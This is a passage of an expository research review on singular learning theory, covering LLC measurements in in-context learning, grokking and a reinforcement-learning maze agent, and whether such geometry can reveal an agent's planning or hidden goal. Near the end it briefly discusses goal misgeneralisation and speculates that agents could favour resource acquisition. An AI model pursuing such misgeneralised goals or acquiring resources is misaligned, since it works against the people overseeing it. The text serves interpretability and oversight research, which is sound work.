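Suppose storing the tasks gives a loss 0.01 lower than ridge regression but an LLC 20 higher (these numbers are invented). The posterior then puts more weight on ridge regression up to about 20,000 examples, and on storing the tasks after that. With more tasks in the training set, ridge regression is closer to optimal and there is more to store. If the loss gap shrinks to 0.001 and the LLC gap grows to 40, the switch comes at about 530,000 examples. With very few tasks, storing them should give both the lower loss and the lower LLC, so the posterior should not favor ridge regression first. Carroll and colleagues apply this reasoning to training steps by analogy.

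The measurements mostly agree with this account. The gap in loss shrank as M grew. The LLC of the finished stored-task networks rose with M and crossed that of ridge regression near the values of M where the detour began to appear. This pattern resembles the invented comparison of rules and a planner.

Surprisingly, the LLC of the stored-task networks levelled off above 32 tasks, although there were still more tasks to store. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these networks may have approximated dMMSE incompletely. If so, even networks that store cases can show the slow growth in LLC that one might take as a sign of a general procedure.

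Near the crossing, a network that stores tasks and a network that performs ridge regression have about the same LLC, much like the invented planner and its 20 rules. The loss helps somewhat to tell them apart, but testing both networks on a new task helps much more, because the two methods make different predictions there. So the study doesn't show that geometry can distinguish algorithms with the same behaviour, which is the hard case for detecting planning.

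Carroll and colleagues identified the algorithms from behaviour, by comparing the networks' predictions with those of the two ideal methods, mainly on sequences like those in training. They say it is unclear whether the networks implement either method faithfully on all inputs. They couldn't measure the LLC of the ideal methods, which have no network parameters to vary. The LLC value for ridge regression comes from networks trained on many tasks, and the values for stored tasks come from networks trained on few, so the comparison mixes the effect of the algorithm with that of the data. Some sampling runs for the networks trained on few tasks also had not fully settled.

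Following a single network through training could avoid these comparisons, but the LLC did not always spike when the network turned away from ridge regression. It spiked at about that time for some of the smaller values of M that produce a detour. For larger ones, the spike was weak or absent, even though the loss on new tasks showed that the network had turned away. The LLC was falling in all the networks at that stage, which may have hidden the switch. The fall was probably due to a collapse of weights like the one in Hoogland and colleagues' regression model.

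The theory also predicts that networks should always switch to using stored tasks eventually, because this is always slightly more accurate than ridge regression. Yet networks trained on 362 or more tasks never left ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues leave open why. The networks may have lacked the capacity to store so many tasks, needed more training, or lost the ability to change late in training. Training may also not follow the Bayesian pattern here.

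### The same competition without the LLC

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the same competition without looking at a network's parameters. They study three problems: linear regression, drawing balls from urns, and classifying items. In each, a memorising predictor that uses the training tasks competes with a generalising predictor that uses only the distribution the tasks came from. For linear regression, these are again dMMSE and ridge regression.

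Their model treats the network's output as a weighted average of the two predictors. After N training steps, the log-odds in favour of memorising are

γ N^(1−α) ΔL − log 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β),

where ΔL is the memorising predictor's advantage in average loss. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the two predictors. To estimate these, Wurgaft and colleagues compress the code and data that each predictor needs and take the smallest file they can get. A longer list of training tasks makes a larger file, so K_M grows with the number of tasks.

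They fit only α, β and γ to the behaviour of the trained networks. The resulting predictions closely match that behaviour in linear regression, with an average R² of 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The model also predicts that the time before a network switches to memorising grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks, and experiments on the urn problem broadly confirmed this.

This account has much in common with that of Carroll and colleagues. In both, a simpler but less accurate solution has an advantage early in training, and evidence gradually overcomes that advantage. The main difference is the penalty for complexity. In the free energy, the penalty is the LLC times log n, so it grows slowly with the data, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues use a fixed prior preference. Wurgaft and colleagues regard the LLC-based account as qualitative, because its measure of complexity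 depends on the architecture and nobody can compute it directly for the ideal predictors.

Their result somewhat weakens the case for the LLC. If file size can explain the transition, then the transition is evidence for some trade-off between loss and complexity, but only weak evidence that the LLC is the right measure of complexity. But one has to know the two predictors in advance to compress them, whereas one can estimate an LLC even for a network whose algorithm is unknown. Wurgaft and colleagues also acknowledge that the link they assume between a predictor's file size and how complex it is to implement in a transformer is too simple, and they suggest that architecture-dependent measures could improve it.

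They offer a possible reason why some networks never switch away from ridge regression. When there are very many tasks, the two predictors give nearly the same outputs, so evidence for memorising accumulates so slowly that the switch might take longer than any practical training run. Carroll and colleagues have some evidence that the cause isn't simply too little training, since the networks near the threshold performed best on new tasks long before training ended.

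The two strategies may not be entirely separate competitors. In a related task, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that networks settle on a hybrid of using the context and recalling stored answers, and that each strategy can help the other develop. An agent could develop a mix of planning and heuristics in a similar way, and it would then be unclear what a switch from one to the other should look like.

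### Grokking

In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, begins to get new examples right. This transition runs in the opposite direction to the one Carroll and colleagues studied, and their trade-off doesn't explain it, because the memorising and general solutions both fit the training data almost perfectly. If the general solution also has the lower LLC, the posterior should prefer it from the start, at least to leading order, so the theory needs smaller terms or the dynamics of training to explain the delay.

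Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested whether free energy could predict the length of the delay before grokking. Lakkapragada trained 500 small networks on addition modulo 53, in which numbers wrap round to 0 after 52. Each network trained on 40 percent of the possible sums, and 168 grokked. Borrowing from the theory of chemical reactions, Lakkapragada hypothesised that the delay would depend exponentially on the change in free energy between the memorising network and the general one.

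The fitted line had the slope Lakkapragada expected, but a low R², so the change in free energy accounted for little of the variation in the delay. (The formula as printed seems to imply the opposite slope, so even the direction of the fit provides little support.) A second test, on the type of autoencoder Chen and colleagues studied, was inconclusive because the slope changed sign with the method used to detect transitions. These results are perhaps not surprising, because the speed of a chemical reaction depends on the barrier between two states, and the difference in free energy between the states doesn't give the barrier's height. Lakkapragada lists a way of estimating the barrier as future work.

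In a side experiment on fitting waves, a wide network meant to memorise had a lower LLC than a simple model built to generalise. The two had different architectures, and the wide network was highly redundant. A low LLC evidently isn't a sign of a general algorithm when the models being compared have different architectures.

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, have a more exact treatment for one architecture. Their networks also perform addition modulo a prime p, and their hidden units square their inputs. Each unit has 3p parameters, one of which is redundant because a change of scale on the way in can cancel a change on the way out. A typical solution with K units therefore has an LLC of

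K(3p − 1)/2,

as long as K isn't too large. With p = 7 and 10 units, that makes 100. If only 6 of the units do distinct work, the LLC falls to 60, under some technical conditions.

Cullen and colleagues conclude that memorising solutions have a higher LLC than general ones, and in their experiments the estimated LLC tracked the onset of generalisation. They note that the LLC ranks the solutions but doesn't determine when training will move from one to the other, because the theory describes what happens as the number of examples grows, whereas grokking happens with a fixed set.

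The formula also shows that the LLC gives little information about the computation itself. It depends only on the number of distinct units and the number of parameters in each, so two typical solutions with the same number of distinct units have the same LLC, even if their units compute different functions.

### Detecting a change and naming an algorithm

One can detect a change of algorithm by comparing a network with its earlier versions, which have the same architecture and can be measured on the same data. Hoogland and colleagues found the boundaries between the language model's stages without needing to know in advance what it would learn. This is an advantage over tests designed for a particular mechanism, which can easily miss one that nobody expected.

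Researchers needed information beyond the geometry to identify the new algorithm. Hoogland and colleagues recognised the induction circuit because earlier work had described it and they could measure its parts. Carroll and colleagues recognised ridge regression because they had the formula and could compare its predictions with the network's. Hoogland and colleagues say that someone still has to interpret a development after a change in degeneracy reveals it, and the post accompanying their paper expresses the hope that later tools will show what circuits implement.

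The LLC doesn't reliably detect changes of algorithm. It can fall for a long time while weights collapse, with no obvious new algorithm, and it can fail to show a switch from ridge regression to stored tasks. A jump in an agent's LLC during training would be a good reason to look for a new planning procedure, but a new set of heuristics could equally cause it. An agent whose LLC changed smoothly might still have begun to plan.

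Researchers might try to identify algorithms by geometry alone, using a library of reference values. They would need many networks with the same architecture and training data, each with an algorithm verified by other means. None of the studies here built such a library, even for ridge regression and stored tasks. A match could also mislead if the library were incomplete, because a missing algorithm could have the same LLC as one of the entries. For example, the hexagon and the pentagon with a constant guess have the same LLC.

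## How is a posterior defined for an agent trained on reward?

The autoencoder, the language model and the regression transformers all learned to predict or reproduce data, so each had a likelihood, which is the probability the network assigns to the data at a given setting of its parameters. The posterior follows from that likelihood. Reward doesn't provide a likelihood, because the number the mouse receives for reaching the cheese in ten moves isn't a probability.

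Elliott and colleagues use regret instead. They prove that the LLC governs the resulting posterior much as it governs the supervised one, but the proof's conditions exclude many stochastic environments.

### From reward to probability

A trajectory is the record of the agent's states, observations and actions in one episode. In the gridworld, a mouse that reaches the cheese on move T receives a return of γ^(T−1), where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. If γ is 0.98 and the cheese is ten moves away, the best possible return is 0.98⁹, or about 0.834. A mouse that wastes two moves gets 0.801, a shortfall of 0.033, and one that never reaches the cheese gets 0, a shortfall of 0.834.

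Write g(τ) for the shortfall of a trajectory τ. The comparison is with the best expected return from that trajectory's own starting state, so a mouse doesn't incur a shortfall merely because it started far from the cheese. The regret G(w) is the average of g(τ) over the trajectories that the policy with parameters w produces. After n trajectories, the posterior is

p(w | data) ∝ exp(−n Gₙ(w)) φ(w),

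where Gₙ(w) is an estimate of the regret from those trajectories and φ(w) is the prior.

Elliott and colleagues take the exponential from a principle in control theory that treats probability as proportional to exp(−cost). The principle, which they trace to Kalman and Todorov, lets one restate a problem about acting well as a problem about predicting well. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013) give an independent reason for the same formula in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*. They consider someone who has a prior over parameters and a loss that connects the parameters to the data, but no probability model of the data. They require that updating on one observation and then another give the same result as updating on both together. Multiplying the prior by exp(−loss) meets this requirement because losses add up over observations and the exponential turns their sum into a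 product, so the order and grouping of the data make no difference. Bissiri and colleagues argue that no other rule of this kind is coherent. When the loss is the negative logarithm of a likelihood, their rule is ordinary Bayesian updating.

Coherence doesn't determine the scale of the loss, because multiplying the loss by any positive constant gives another coherent posterior. A constant near zero leaves the posterior close to the prior, and a very large one concentrates it on the best-fitting parameters. Bissiri and colleagues describe several ways to choose the constant and don't recommend one above the others. Unlike a likelihood, a reward doesn't determine the constant. If the mouse's reward for reaching the cheese were 2 instead of 1, every regret would double, and 5,000 trajectories would move the posterior as far as 10,000 did before.

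The LLC doesn't depend on this choice, because doubling the regret changes the volume of nearly optimal parameters by a constant factor and doesn't change the exponent. But the units of reward do affect any claim about how much data it takes for the posterior to move from one policy to another.

### Trajectories from older policies

Unlike in supervised learning, an agent's training data depend on its policy, which selects the actions in each trajectory. This policy changes during training, so the accumulated data come from many different policies. Elliott and colleagues therefore store each trajectory τᵢ with the parameters wᵢ of the policy that produced it.

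The posterior needs an estimate of the regret at every w, including parameter settings that have never produced a trajectory. A plain average of the shortfalls won't do, because it comes out the same for every w. It estimates the average regret of the policies that gathered the data. The standard remedy is importance sampling, which weights each trajectory by how much more or less likely the candidate policy would have been to produce it:

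Gₙ(w) = (1/n) Σ [q_w(τᵢ) / q_wᵢ(τᵢ)] g(τᵢ).

Here q_w(τ) is the probability of trajectory τ under the policy with parameters w.

In an invented task with a single choice, going left has a shortfall of 0.5 and going right has none. An older policy went left in 80 of 100 trajectories, and we want to use those trajectories to estimate the regret of a candidate policy that goes left 10 percent of the time. The candidate's true regret is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, but the plain average over the old trajectories is 0.4. With importance weights, each left-going trajectory counts 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 times and each right-going one counts 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 times. The estimate becomes (80 × 0.125 × 0.5 + 20 × 4.5 × 0)/100 = 0.05, which matches the true regret.

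It might seem that these weights require a full description of the environment, since the probability of a trajectory depends on how the environment responds to each action. Written out, that probability is

q_w(τ) = Λ(s₀) p(o₀|s₀) ∏ π_w(aₜ|oₜ₋₁) p(sₜ|sₜ₋₁, aₜ) p(oₜ|sₜ).

Λ gives the chance of the starting state s₀, the factors p describe how the environment moves between states and what it shows the agent, and π_w(aₜ|oₜ₋₁) is the probability that the policy picks action aₜ after observing oₜ₋₁. Only π_w depends on the parameters. In the ratio of two such probabilities for the same trajectory, Λ and every p appear above and below the line and cancel, which leaves

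q_w(τ)/q_wᵢ(τ) = ∏ π_w(aₜ|oₜ₋₁) / π_wᵢ(aₜ|oₜ₋₁).

Anyone with both networks and a record of the observations and actions can compute the weight without knowing how the environment works. The environment still affects the regret, because it determines what each action leads to and how much reward it brings. A world model inside the agent can affect the geometry only through the regret.

Importance weights have well-known drawbacks. The estimate requires every data-gathering policy to give some probability to every action the candidate might take, because a policy that never goes right provides no information about going right. The weights also multiply over time, so a handful of trajectories can dominate the estimate. If a candidate gives each action in a trajectory a probability 10 percent higher than the old policy did, the weight after 64 steps, the length of a rollout in the gridworld,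 is about 450. If each probability is 10 percent lower, the weight is about 0.001.

REINFORCE is a basic method for training agents on reward, and the gradient of the estimated regret gives the version of it that learns from trajectories generated by older policies. The posterior and this training algorithm therefore share an objective, but this does not imply that training ends up where the posterior is concentrated.

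### Regret against complexity

The main theorem describes how much posterior weight collects around a local minimum w₀ of the regret. For a small region U around it, the weight before normalisation is approximately

c · exp(−n Gₙ(w₀)) · n^(−λ) · (log n)^(m−1),

where λ is the LLC, m is its multiplicity and c doesn't grow or shrink with n. The exponential penalises the regret at the minimum itself. The factor n^(−λ) is essentially a volume. After n trajectories, a parameter is nearly as good as w₀ as long as its excess regret is below about 1/n, and by the definition of the LLC such parameters take up a volume of about n^(−λ).

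Taking minus the logarithm gives the free energy, in the same form as for supervised learning:

Fₙ(U) = n Gₙ(w₀) + λ log n + smaller terms.

Now compare two policies. The simple one has regret G₁ and LLC λ₁, and the accurate one has a lower regret G₂ and a higher LLC λ₂. Their free energies are equal when

n G₁ + λ₁ log n = n G₂ + λ₂ log n,

or, after rearranging,

n / log n = (λ₂ − λ₁) / (G₁ − G₂).

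The solution is the critical sample size. Below it the posterior favours the simple policy, and above it the accurate one.

Suppose the LLC difference is 98, about the gap Elliott and colleagues measured between the first two phases of their agent, and the regret difference is 0.1, a value invented for this example. Then n/log n must equal 980, so n is about 8,900. (There is another solution just above n = 1, but the formula only holds for large n.) The table shows how abruptly the preference changes.

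| Trajectories | Regret difference × n | LLC difference × log n | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 800 | 881 | about 10³⁵ to 1 for the simple policy |
| 8,800 | 880 | 890 | about 24,000 to 1 for the simple policy |
| 8,900 | 890 | 891 | about 3 to 1 for the simple policy |
| 9,000 | 900 | 892 | about 2,200 to 1 for the accurate policy |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 903 | about 10⁴² to 1 for the accurate policy |

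The odds depend exponentially on the difference in free energy, so a gradual change in n produces a sudden switch. Chen and colleagues studied the same kind of Bayesian phase transition in the autoencoder, with loss instead of regret.

The figure of 8,900 is rough because the formula leaves out smaller terms, including one from the prior. If these terms added 500 to the accurate policy's free energy, as they might in a network with many thousands of parameters, the switch would move to about 14,400 trajectories. Elliott and colleagues note that a change of prior can delay or remove a transition, and they treat whether the smaller terms can be ignored as an empirical question. The critical size also can't be a literal forecast of when the switch will happen during training, because a single training step in the gridworld uses 9,600 trajectories.

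One can also fix the amount of data and calculate how much extra regret a given reduction in complexity offsets. With 100,000 trajectories, n/log n is about 8,700, so a policy with 0.01 more regret than another still gets more posterior weight if its LLC is lower by more than 87. Elliott and colleagues suggest that goal misgeneralisation is arguably an example, with a simple wrong policy favoured over a more complex right one. More speculatively, they suggest that an agent trained in many environments might do best with a strategy tailored to each, but a common strategy such as acquiring resources may be simpler to represent, and the posterior could favour it even if its regret is higher. This resembles the compression argument for planning, except that here the general strategy can be favoured despite performing worse.

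When two agents have equal regret, as the two mice do on an empty board, the equation has no solution, because the agent with the lower LLC has the higher posterior probability at every sample size.

### When the theorem applies

The central condition is that no trajectory the agent could produce earns more than the best expected return from its starting state. This always holds in a deterministic environment, because the starting state and the actions determine everything that follows. For any trajectory, some policy would therefore produce it every time from that starting state, so the best expected return is at least as high as what that trajectory earns.

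Randomness usually violates the condition. Suppose the cheese is one move away but each move fails one time in ten. The best expected return is then about 0.998, because the mouse sometimes needs more than one try. Nine times in ten, the mouse reaches the cheese on its first try and receives 1, which exceeds the expected return, so the theorem no longer covers the gridworld after even this small change. The condition still allows a random starting position and randomness that doesn't affect the return.

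An optimal policy's shortfalls average zero. If no shortfall can be negative, each must be zero, so the policy's estimated regret is zero whatever the data. Near that policy, the noise in the estimate shrinks along with the regret. (If a trajectory's weighted shortfall always lies between 0 and some bound b, its average square is at most b times its average.) But if lucky trajectories can have negative shortfalls, gains and losses can cancel in the average. The true regret may then be almost flat while the estimate still fluctuates a good deal, which can hide the geometry that the theorem relies on.

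In their acknowledgements, Elliott and colleagues thank Edmund Lau, the lead author of the paper on the local learning coefficient, for finding an error in their original version of this condition. They say that going beyond the current version will need new techniques. One possible starting point is Nagayasu and Watanabe's work on a case where the optimal probability distribution is not unique and the free energy contains a larger term.

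Local minima that are not global need a further condition, even in a deterministic environment. For example, if always heading for the top-left corner is such a minimum, a small change to that policy may help when the cheese is elsewhere and hurt when it is in the corner. The individual effects then have both signs, so the argument about non-negative shortfalls fails. Elliott and colleagues instead assume that the average squared change in a trajectory's weighted shortfall is at most a constant times the change in regret. They prove this for optimal policies, given bounded shortfalls and weights, but not for other minima. Two policies with different regret can't both be optimal, so every critical sample size depends on this assumption for at least one of the policies.

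The proof also assumes that the policies gathering the data approach a fixed policy that isn't optimal. The action probabilities must be analytic functions of the parameters, which means that a power series describes them near every point. Networks with sigmoid or GeLU units meet this condition, but the gridworld network uses ReLU units, which have a kink at zero, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover it. The result for deterministic environments also requires that the network can represent an optimal policy exactly. The gridworld network can come very close to one but not reach it, because its softmax gives every action a nonzero probability. Such mismatches are common when people apply singular learning theory to real networks and may well be harmless, but that doesn't follow from the theorem alone.

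### Estimating the LLC of an agent

Going by the layer sizes that Elliott and colleagues list, their network has just under 200,000 parameters, far too many to measure volumes directly, so they estimate the LLC by sampling, as Lau and colleagues did for supervised networks. To see why this works, suppose we draw parameters near a trained solution w* with probability proportional to exp(−nβ G(w)), where β, the inverse temperature, controls how strongly regret counts. If the volume with excess regret below ε grows as ε^λ, then the excess regret x of a random sample has a density proportional to

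x^(λ−1) exp(−nβ x).

This is a gamma distribution, and its mean is λ/(nβ). Multiplying the average excess regret by nβ therefore gives the LLC.

The sampling distribution uses the true regret G instead of the estimate Gₙ, so the measurement does not use a fixed data set. Elliott and colleagues show that this gives the same LLC in the limit of large nβ. Using G lets the sampler collect new trajectories from its current policy at every step, which usually produces less noise than reweighting old ones. Importance weights are therefore hardly used in the measurement, although they are essential to the theory of the posterior.

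The sampler starts at the trained parameters w*. At each step it lets the current policy act in a batch of levels, estimates the gradient of the regret from the results, and updates the parameters by

w_new = w + (ε/2) [−nβ ∇G(w) + (w* − w)/σ²] + √ε η,

where ε is now the step size. The term with w* is the pull towards the trained solution, and η is random Gaussian noise. The average of the excess regret leaves out an initial stretch of steps. In practice Elliott and colleagues use a preconditioned version of SGLD, which adapts the step size to each parameter.

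For each estimate, they ran 5 chains of 6,000 steps with 4,800 levels per step, or 144 million levels. They used five chains instead of the four usual in supervised learning because the average regret varies more between chains than a supervised loss does. They set nβ to 1,000, the learning rate to 10⁻⁶ and the localisation strength, which is 1/σ², to 200. The estimate depends only on the product nβ, but with the customary β = 1/log n, an nβ of 1,000 corresponds to about 9,100 trajectories.

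The pull lowers the estimate. Suppose the regret rises as 0.1w² when one parameter moves a distance w from its trained value. This direction should add 1/2 to the LLC. But the regret and the pull each contribute 100w² to the exponent, so the samples stay closer to the solution than they would without the pull, and the direction adds only 1/4. If the regret rises as 0.001w², the direction adds only about 0.005. The estimator therefore counts steep directions almost fully and treats gentle ones as flat. The localisation strength and nβ together determine how steep a direction must be to count.

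Regret also has an upper limit, which causes a problem that supervised learning mostly avoids. Returns in the gridworld lie between 0 and 1, so with nβ at 1,000 no LLC estimate can exceed 1,000, and an estimate of 100 already means that the sampled policies lose 0.1 of return on average. Once an agent has lost its skill, it wanders, and moving its parameters further barely changes its regret. A classifier's cross-entropy loss has no upper limit and still carries information when the network performs badly.

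Elliott and colleagues describe three ways in which sampling can go wrong.

| What the sampler does | Settings that cause it | Problem for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Often performs better than the trained agent | weak pull, high nβ, low learning rate | It is training the agent further, and the excess regret can turn negative |
| Performs about as badly as a generic policy | weak pull, low nβ, high learning rate | The average reflects the ceiling on regret and not the local geometry |
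| Stays where regret hardly differs from the trained agent's | strong pull, low nβ | Noise swamps the difference |

Elliott and colleagues looked for settings that avoid all of these problems and ran the chains long enough for the average regret to settle. Even then, a sampler with a constant step size generally doesn't draw from exactly the intended distribution. They expect this to bias the LLC somewhat and leave the size of the bias as an open problem.

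One can also average quantities other than excess regret over the same sampling distribution. *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, the follow-up by Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), bases its susceptibilities on such averages.

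## What did complexity estimates show as an agent learned to reach its goal?

Elliott and colleagues trained their mouse on episodes in which the cheese was either in the top-left corner of the board or in a randomly chosen cell. The share of episodes with random placement is called α. When α is 0, the network learns only to go to the corner. When α is 1, it learns to seek the cheese without first going through a corner-seeking stage. At values in between, the mouse goes through several quite different policies during training, so one can check whether the LLC changes when the policy does.

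Most of the results come from runs with α = 0.6 and a discount factor γ of 0.98. Elliott and colleagues picked these values because they gave the highest proportion of runs with two transitions. This is a reasonable way to get clean data, but it means the results describe the conditions where the stages are easiest to see.

### Training the mouse

The network receives the board as an image with three channels, one each for walls, mouse and cheese, along with the mouse's previous move. It has 15 convolutional layers, which look for the same small patterns everywhere in the image, followed by a few ordinary layers that give a probability to each of the four moves. Elliott and colleagues based the network on a design with a memory component, which they left out. So if the network plans, it has to do so from scratch at every step, in a single pass through its layers.

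In REINFORCE training, the mouse plays a batch of episodes, and then each move is made more likely in proportion to the discounted reward that came after it. If the mouse reaches the cheese on its tenth move, the tenth move gets a weight of 1 and the first a weight of 0.98⁹, or about 0.83. Moves in an episode that never reaches the cheese get no weight. This procedure doesn't require the network to predict the next board or compare routes.

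The board has only 14,520 positions, and 72,600 combinations of a position with a previous move (or with no previous move, at the start of an episode), so Elliott and colleagues could compute the regret exactly. The regret curves therefore contain no sampling error, unlike the LLC curves.

### Three policies and some variants

The network starts out moving the mouse at random. It soon enters a first phase in which it moves up half the time and left half the time, wherever the mouse and the cheese are. This policy works fairly well when the cheese is in the top-left corner, because the mouse gets there eventually. Starting five rows below the cheese and five columns to its right, the mouse needs about 12.5 moves on average, while the shortest path takes 10. It wastes the extra moves bumping into whichever wall it reaches first.

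In the second phase, the mouse takes a shortest path to the corner, choosing one that passes through the cheese if such a path exists. For instance, when the cheese is straight above the mouse, it goes up rather than left. In the third phase, the mouse goes directly to the cheese, wherever the cheese is.

We can work out how often an ideal version of each policy would find the cheese. A blind mouse visits an average of 10 of the other 120 cells on its way to the corner, so it finds randomly placed cheese about one time in 12. The corner-seeking mouse finds it when the cheese is neither below the mouse nor to its right, which is true of 4,235 of the 14,520 possible placements of mouse and cheese, or 29 percent. With α = 0.6, the blind mouse would succeed in about 45 percent of training episodes, the corner-seeking mouse in 57.5 percent and the cheese-seeking mouse in all of them.

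Some policies are less tidy. One variant of the second phase goes to the corner and ignores the cheese. Another, seen only occasionally, behaves optimally when the mouse is level with the cheese or to the right of it, but not when the cheese is further right. This mouse has learned to go down for cheese but not yet to go right. It looks as though these networks learned to respond to different directions one at a time, as one would expect of a heuristic bundle, although a planner with an incomplete map might develop similarly.

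### Deciding when a phase begins

Elliott and colleagues identified the phases automatically from behaviour alone. They treat a policy as a list of 58,080 probabilities, four for each position. The blind policy is a single point in this space, while the other phases are regions, because a mouse that has to go both up and left can make those moves in any order and still follow a shortest path. A network counts as in a phase if its distance from that phase's point or region is less than 15 percent of the largest possible distance.

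The choice of a 15 percent tolerance matters somewhat. Above 16 percent, the method detects the corner-seeking phase too early, because the tolerance exceeds the distance between this phase and the blind one. Below 5 percent, it detects nothing. Varying the tolerance between 12 and 16 percent changes the number of saved checkpoints between the starts of the first and second phases by no more than 10 percent, but lowering it to 8.5 percent increases that number by up to 43 percent. The boundary between the second and third phases matters less for the LLC results, since Elliott and colleagues found that the estimates in those phases depended little on the tolerance.

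They trained about 25 networks for each of 12 combinations of α and γ, with α between 0.4 and 0.7 and γ at 0.97, 0.98 or 0.99. Every setting led quickly to the blind policy, but the second phase was less dependable:

| Setting | Was there a corner-seeking phase? |
|---|---|
| α = 0.6, γ = 0.98 | all three phases detected in 23 of 25 runs |
| α = 0.7, γ = 0.98 | in some runs; others went straight from blind to cheese-seeking |
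| α = 0.6 or 0.7, γ = 0.99 | never |

Where the corner-seeking phase did occur, a simple formula predicts how many training steps it took to get there from the blind policy:

steps ≈ −180 + 688α + 15.1/(1 − γ).

The fit has an R² of 0.993 and is never wrong by more than about 9 percent. With α at 0.6, it gives about 740 steps when γ is 0.97 and about 990 when γ is 0.98. The increase with γ makes sense because a large part of what the mouse gains by going straight to the corner is time, and saving time is worth less to an agent that discounts the future only slightly.

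### The estimates in each phase

Elliott and colleagues estimated the LLC for the 25 runs with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98. They used six checkpoints in each phase, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and computed the averages from the inner four.

| Phase | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Blind, up or left | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| Corner-seeking | 126.2 | 47.0 |
| Cheese-seeking | 328.7 | 85.2 |

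The complexity estimate rose sharply at each transition while the regret fell. Elliott and colleagues call this pattern opposing staircases, and they had predicted it by extending Chen and colleagues' conjecture about Bayesian phase transitions to agents. Within the second and third phases, the estimate also drifted down after the behaviour had settled.

The norm of the weights rose steadily from about 70 to 77 during training, with no steps at the transitions and no decline within the phases. Weight growth alone therefore does not explain the rise in the LLC, which reflects something about the phases that this cruder measure does not capture.

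We can be more confident in the order of these estimates than in their exact values. Another version of the paper gives similar means of 29.5, 125.5 and 328.3, but the January 2026 version gives 41.5 for the blind phase, averaged over several settings of α and γ. The estimates also vary widely between networks. An estimate of 210 would be 1.8 standard deviations above the mean for corner-seeking and 1.4 below the mean for cheese-seeking, so a single measurement of an unfamiliar network could leave us quite unsure which policy it had. The jump is much easier to see when we follow one network through training.

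### Is the LLC only tracking regret?

If the estimated LLC were a linear function of regret, it would add no information beyond the regret itself. This is a concern because the estimator multiplies lost return by 1,000, so a policy that earns little can't have a high estimate. An ideal blind mouse earns about 0.35 per episode, so its estimate can't go much above 350, while the cheese-seeking mouse earns about 0.86 and could in principle reach 860. The measured values are well below these limits, but the estimate and the regret are both on the same scale of returns, so some connection between them wouldn't be surprising.

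Elliott and colleagues tested whether the LLC was linearly related to regret by comparing two slopes. In each run, they divided the rise in the LLC by the change in regret, once for the first transition and once for the second. If the relation were linear, the two slopes should be equal on average, but they differed across the 23 runs with all three phases (t = 4.74, p ≈ 0.0001).

This rules out an exactly linear relation, but a rough calculation suggests that the relation is close to linear. For ideal versions of the three policies, with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, the regrets are about 0.51, 0.37 and 0. A straight line through the first and third phases would put the LLC of the second at about 110, compared with the measured mean of 126. Most of the variation in the LLC between phases is associated with regret.

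The direction of the departure is a problem for the theory. The critical sample size for a switch between two policies grows with the LLC difference divided by the regret difference. This ratio is about 700 for the switch from blind to corner-seeking and about 540 for the switch from corner-seeking to cheese-seeking, so the second switch would come before the first. The posterior would favour the blind policy when there are few trajectories, then switch directly to the cheese-seeking policy at around 5,000. It would never favour the corner-seeking policy, whose LLC is slightly too high for the amount it reduces regret. The published test statistic supports the same conclusion.

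This calculation uses ideal policies and imperfect LLC estimates, and it omits the smaller terms in the free energy. Correcting any of these could make the middle policy the favoured one at some point. Raising α or γ would make the corner-seeking policy slightly less favourable still if the LLCs stayed the same, which agrees with where training skipped it. Even so, most runs with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98 stayed with that policy for a long time. The staircases support the prediction that complexity rises as regret falls, but they give less support to the idea that the trade-off between the two explains why training pauses where it does.

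### Boards where both policies are optimal

Elliott and colleagues avoided this problem by holding regret fixed. They took networks trained on the mixture and estimated their LLC only on boards with the cheese in the top-left corner. On these boards, corner-seeking and cheese-seeking policies both follow a shortest path to the cheese and have zero regret, so a change in the LLC between the second and third phases could not come from a difference in performance. Of the study's results, this one comes closest to detecting a hidden difference between agents that behave alike.

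Such a difference could plausibly arise because a mouse that always heads for the corner doesn't need to know where the cheese is. On these boards, damaging the part of the network that locates the cheese would do no harm. A cheese-seeking mouse might depend on that part even when the cheese is in the corner, so the same damage could send it the wrong way. Its parameters would then be more tightly constrained and its LLC would be higher. In that case the LLC would reflect something about the agent's goal that couldn't be seen from its performance on these boards. The actual corner-seeking phase complicates this explanation, because those mice do take some account of the cheese and pass through it when it isn't in the corner. They may or may not use the same machinery when it is.

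In the abstract of the January 2026 version, Elliott and colleagues highlighted that the LLC detected transitions even on states where the policies had the same regret, and suggested that it captures changes in the underlying algorithm. They left this claim out of the abstract and conclusion of a later version. In an appendix, they describe the transition as "frequently visible", as a spike in the estimate or a rapid change in its slope. They add that the estimates vary much more, both within and between runs, than those made on the full mixture of boards. They think better sampler settings might help, but did not pursue this.

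The more cautious wording seems right. A spike can usefully show that something changed at a certain point in training. But it can't show which policy a finished network has unless the LLC after the spike differs reliably from the LLC before it, and with so much variation, it isn't clear that it does. A fair test would be to have someone sort a set of finished networks, half corner-seeking and half cheese-seeking, using only LLCs measured on corner boards. Elliott and colleagues show curves for individual runs and don't attempt this classification.

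The extra variation may come partly from the method. When the cheese is always in the corner, corner-seeking, cheese-seeking and many policies in between are all optimal. A sampler that starts from a cheese-seeking network can then drift towards another optimal policy without any change in regret, and only the pull towards the starting point holds it back. This may make the LLC harder to estimate.

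### Goals that coincide in training

The difference between corner-seeking and cheese-seeking matters for safety because of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns the wrong goal even though the reward was correct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) retells a standard example, in which an agent is rewarded if and only if it collects a coin. The agent learns to go to the end of the level instead, because doing so was closely correlated with collecting the coin during training.

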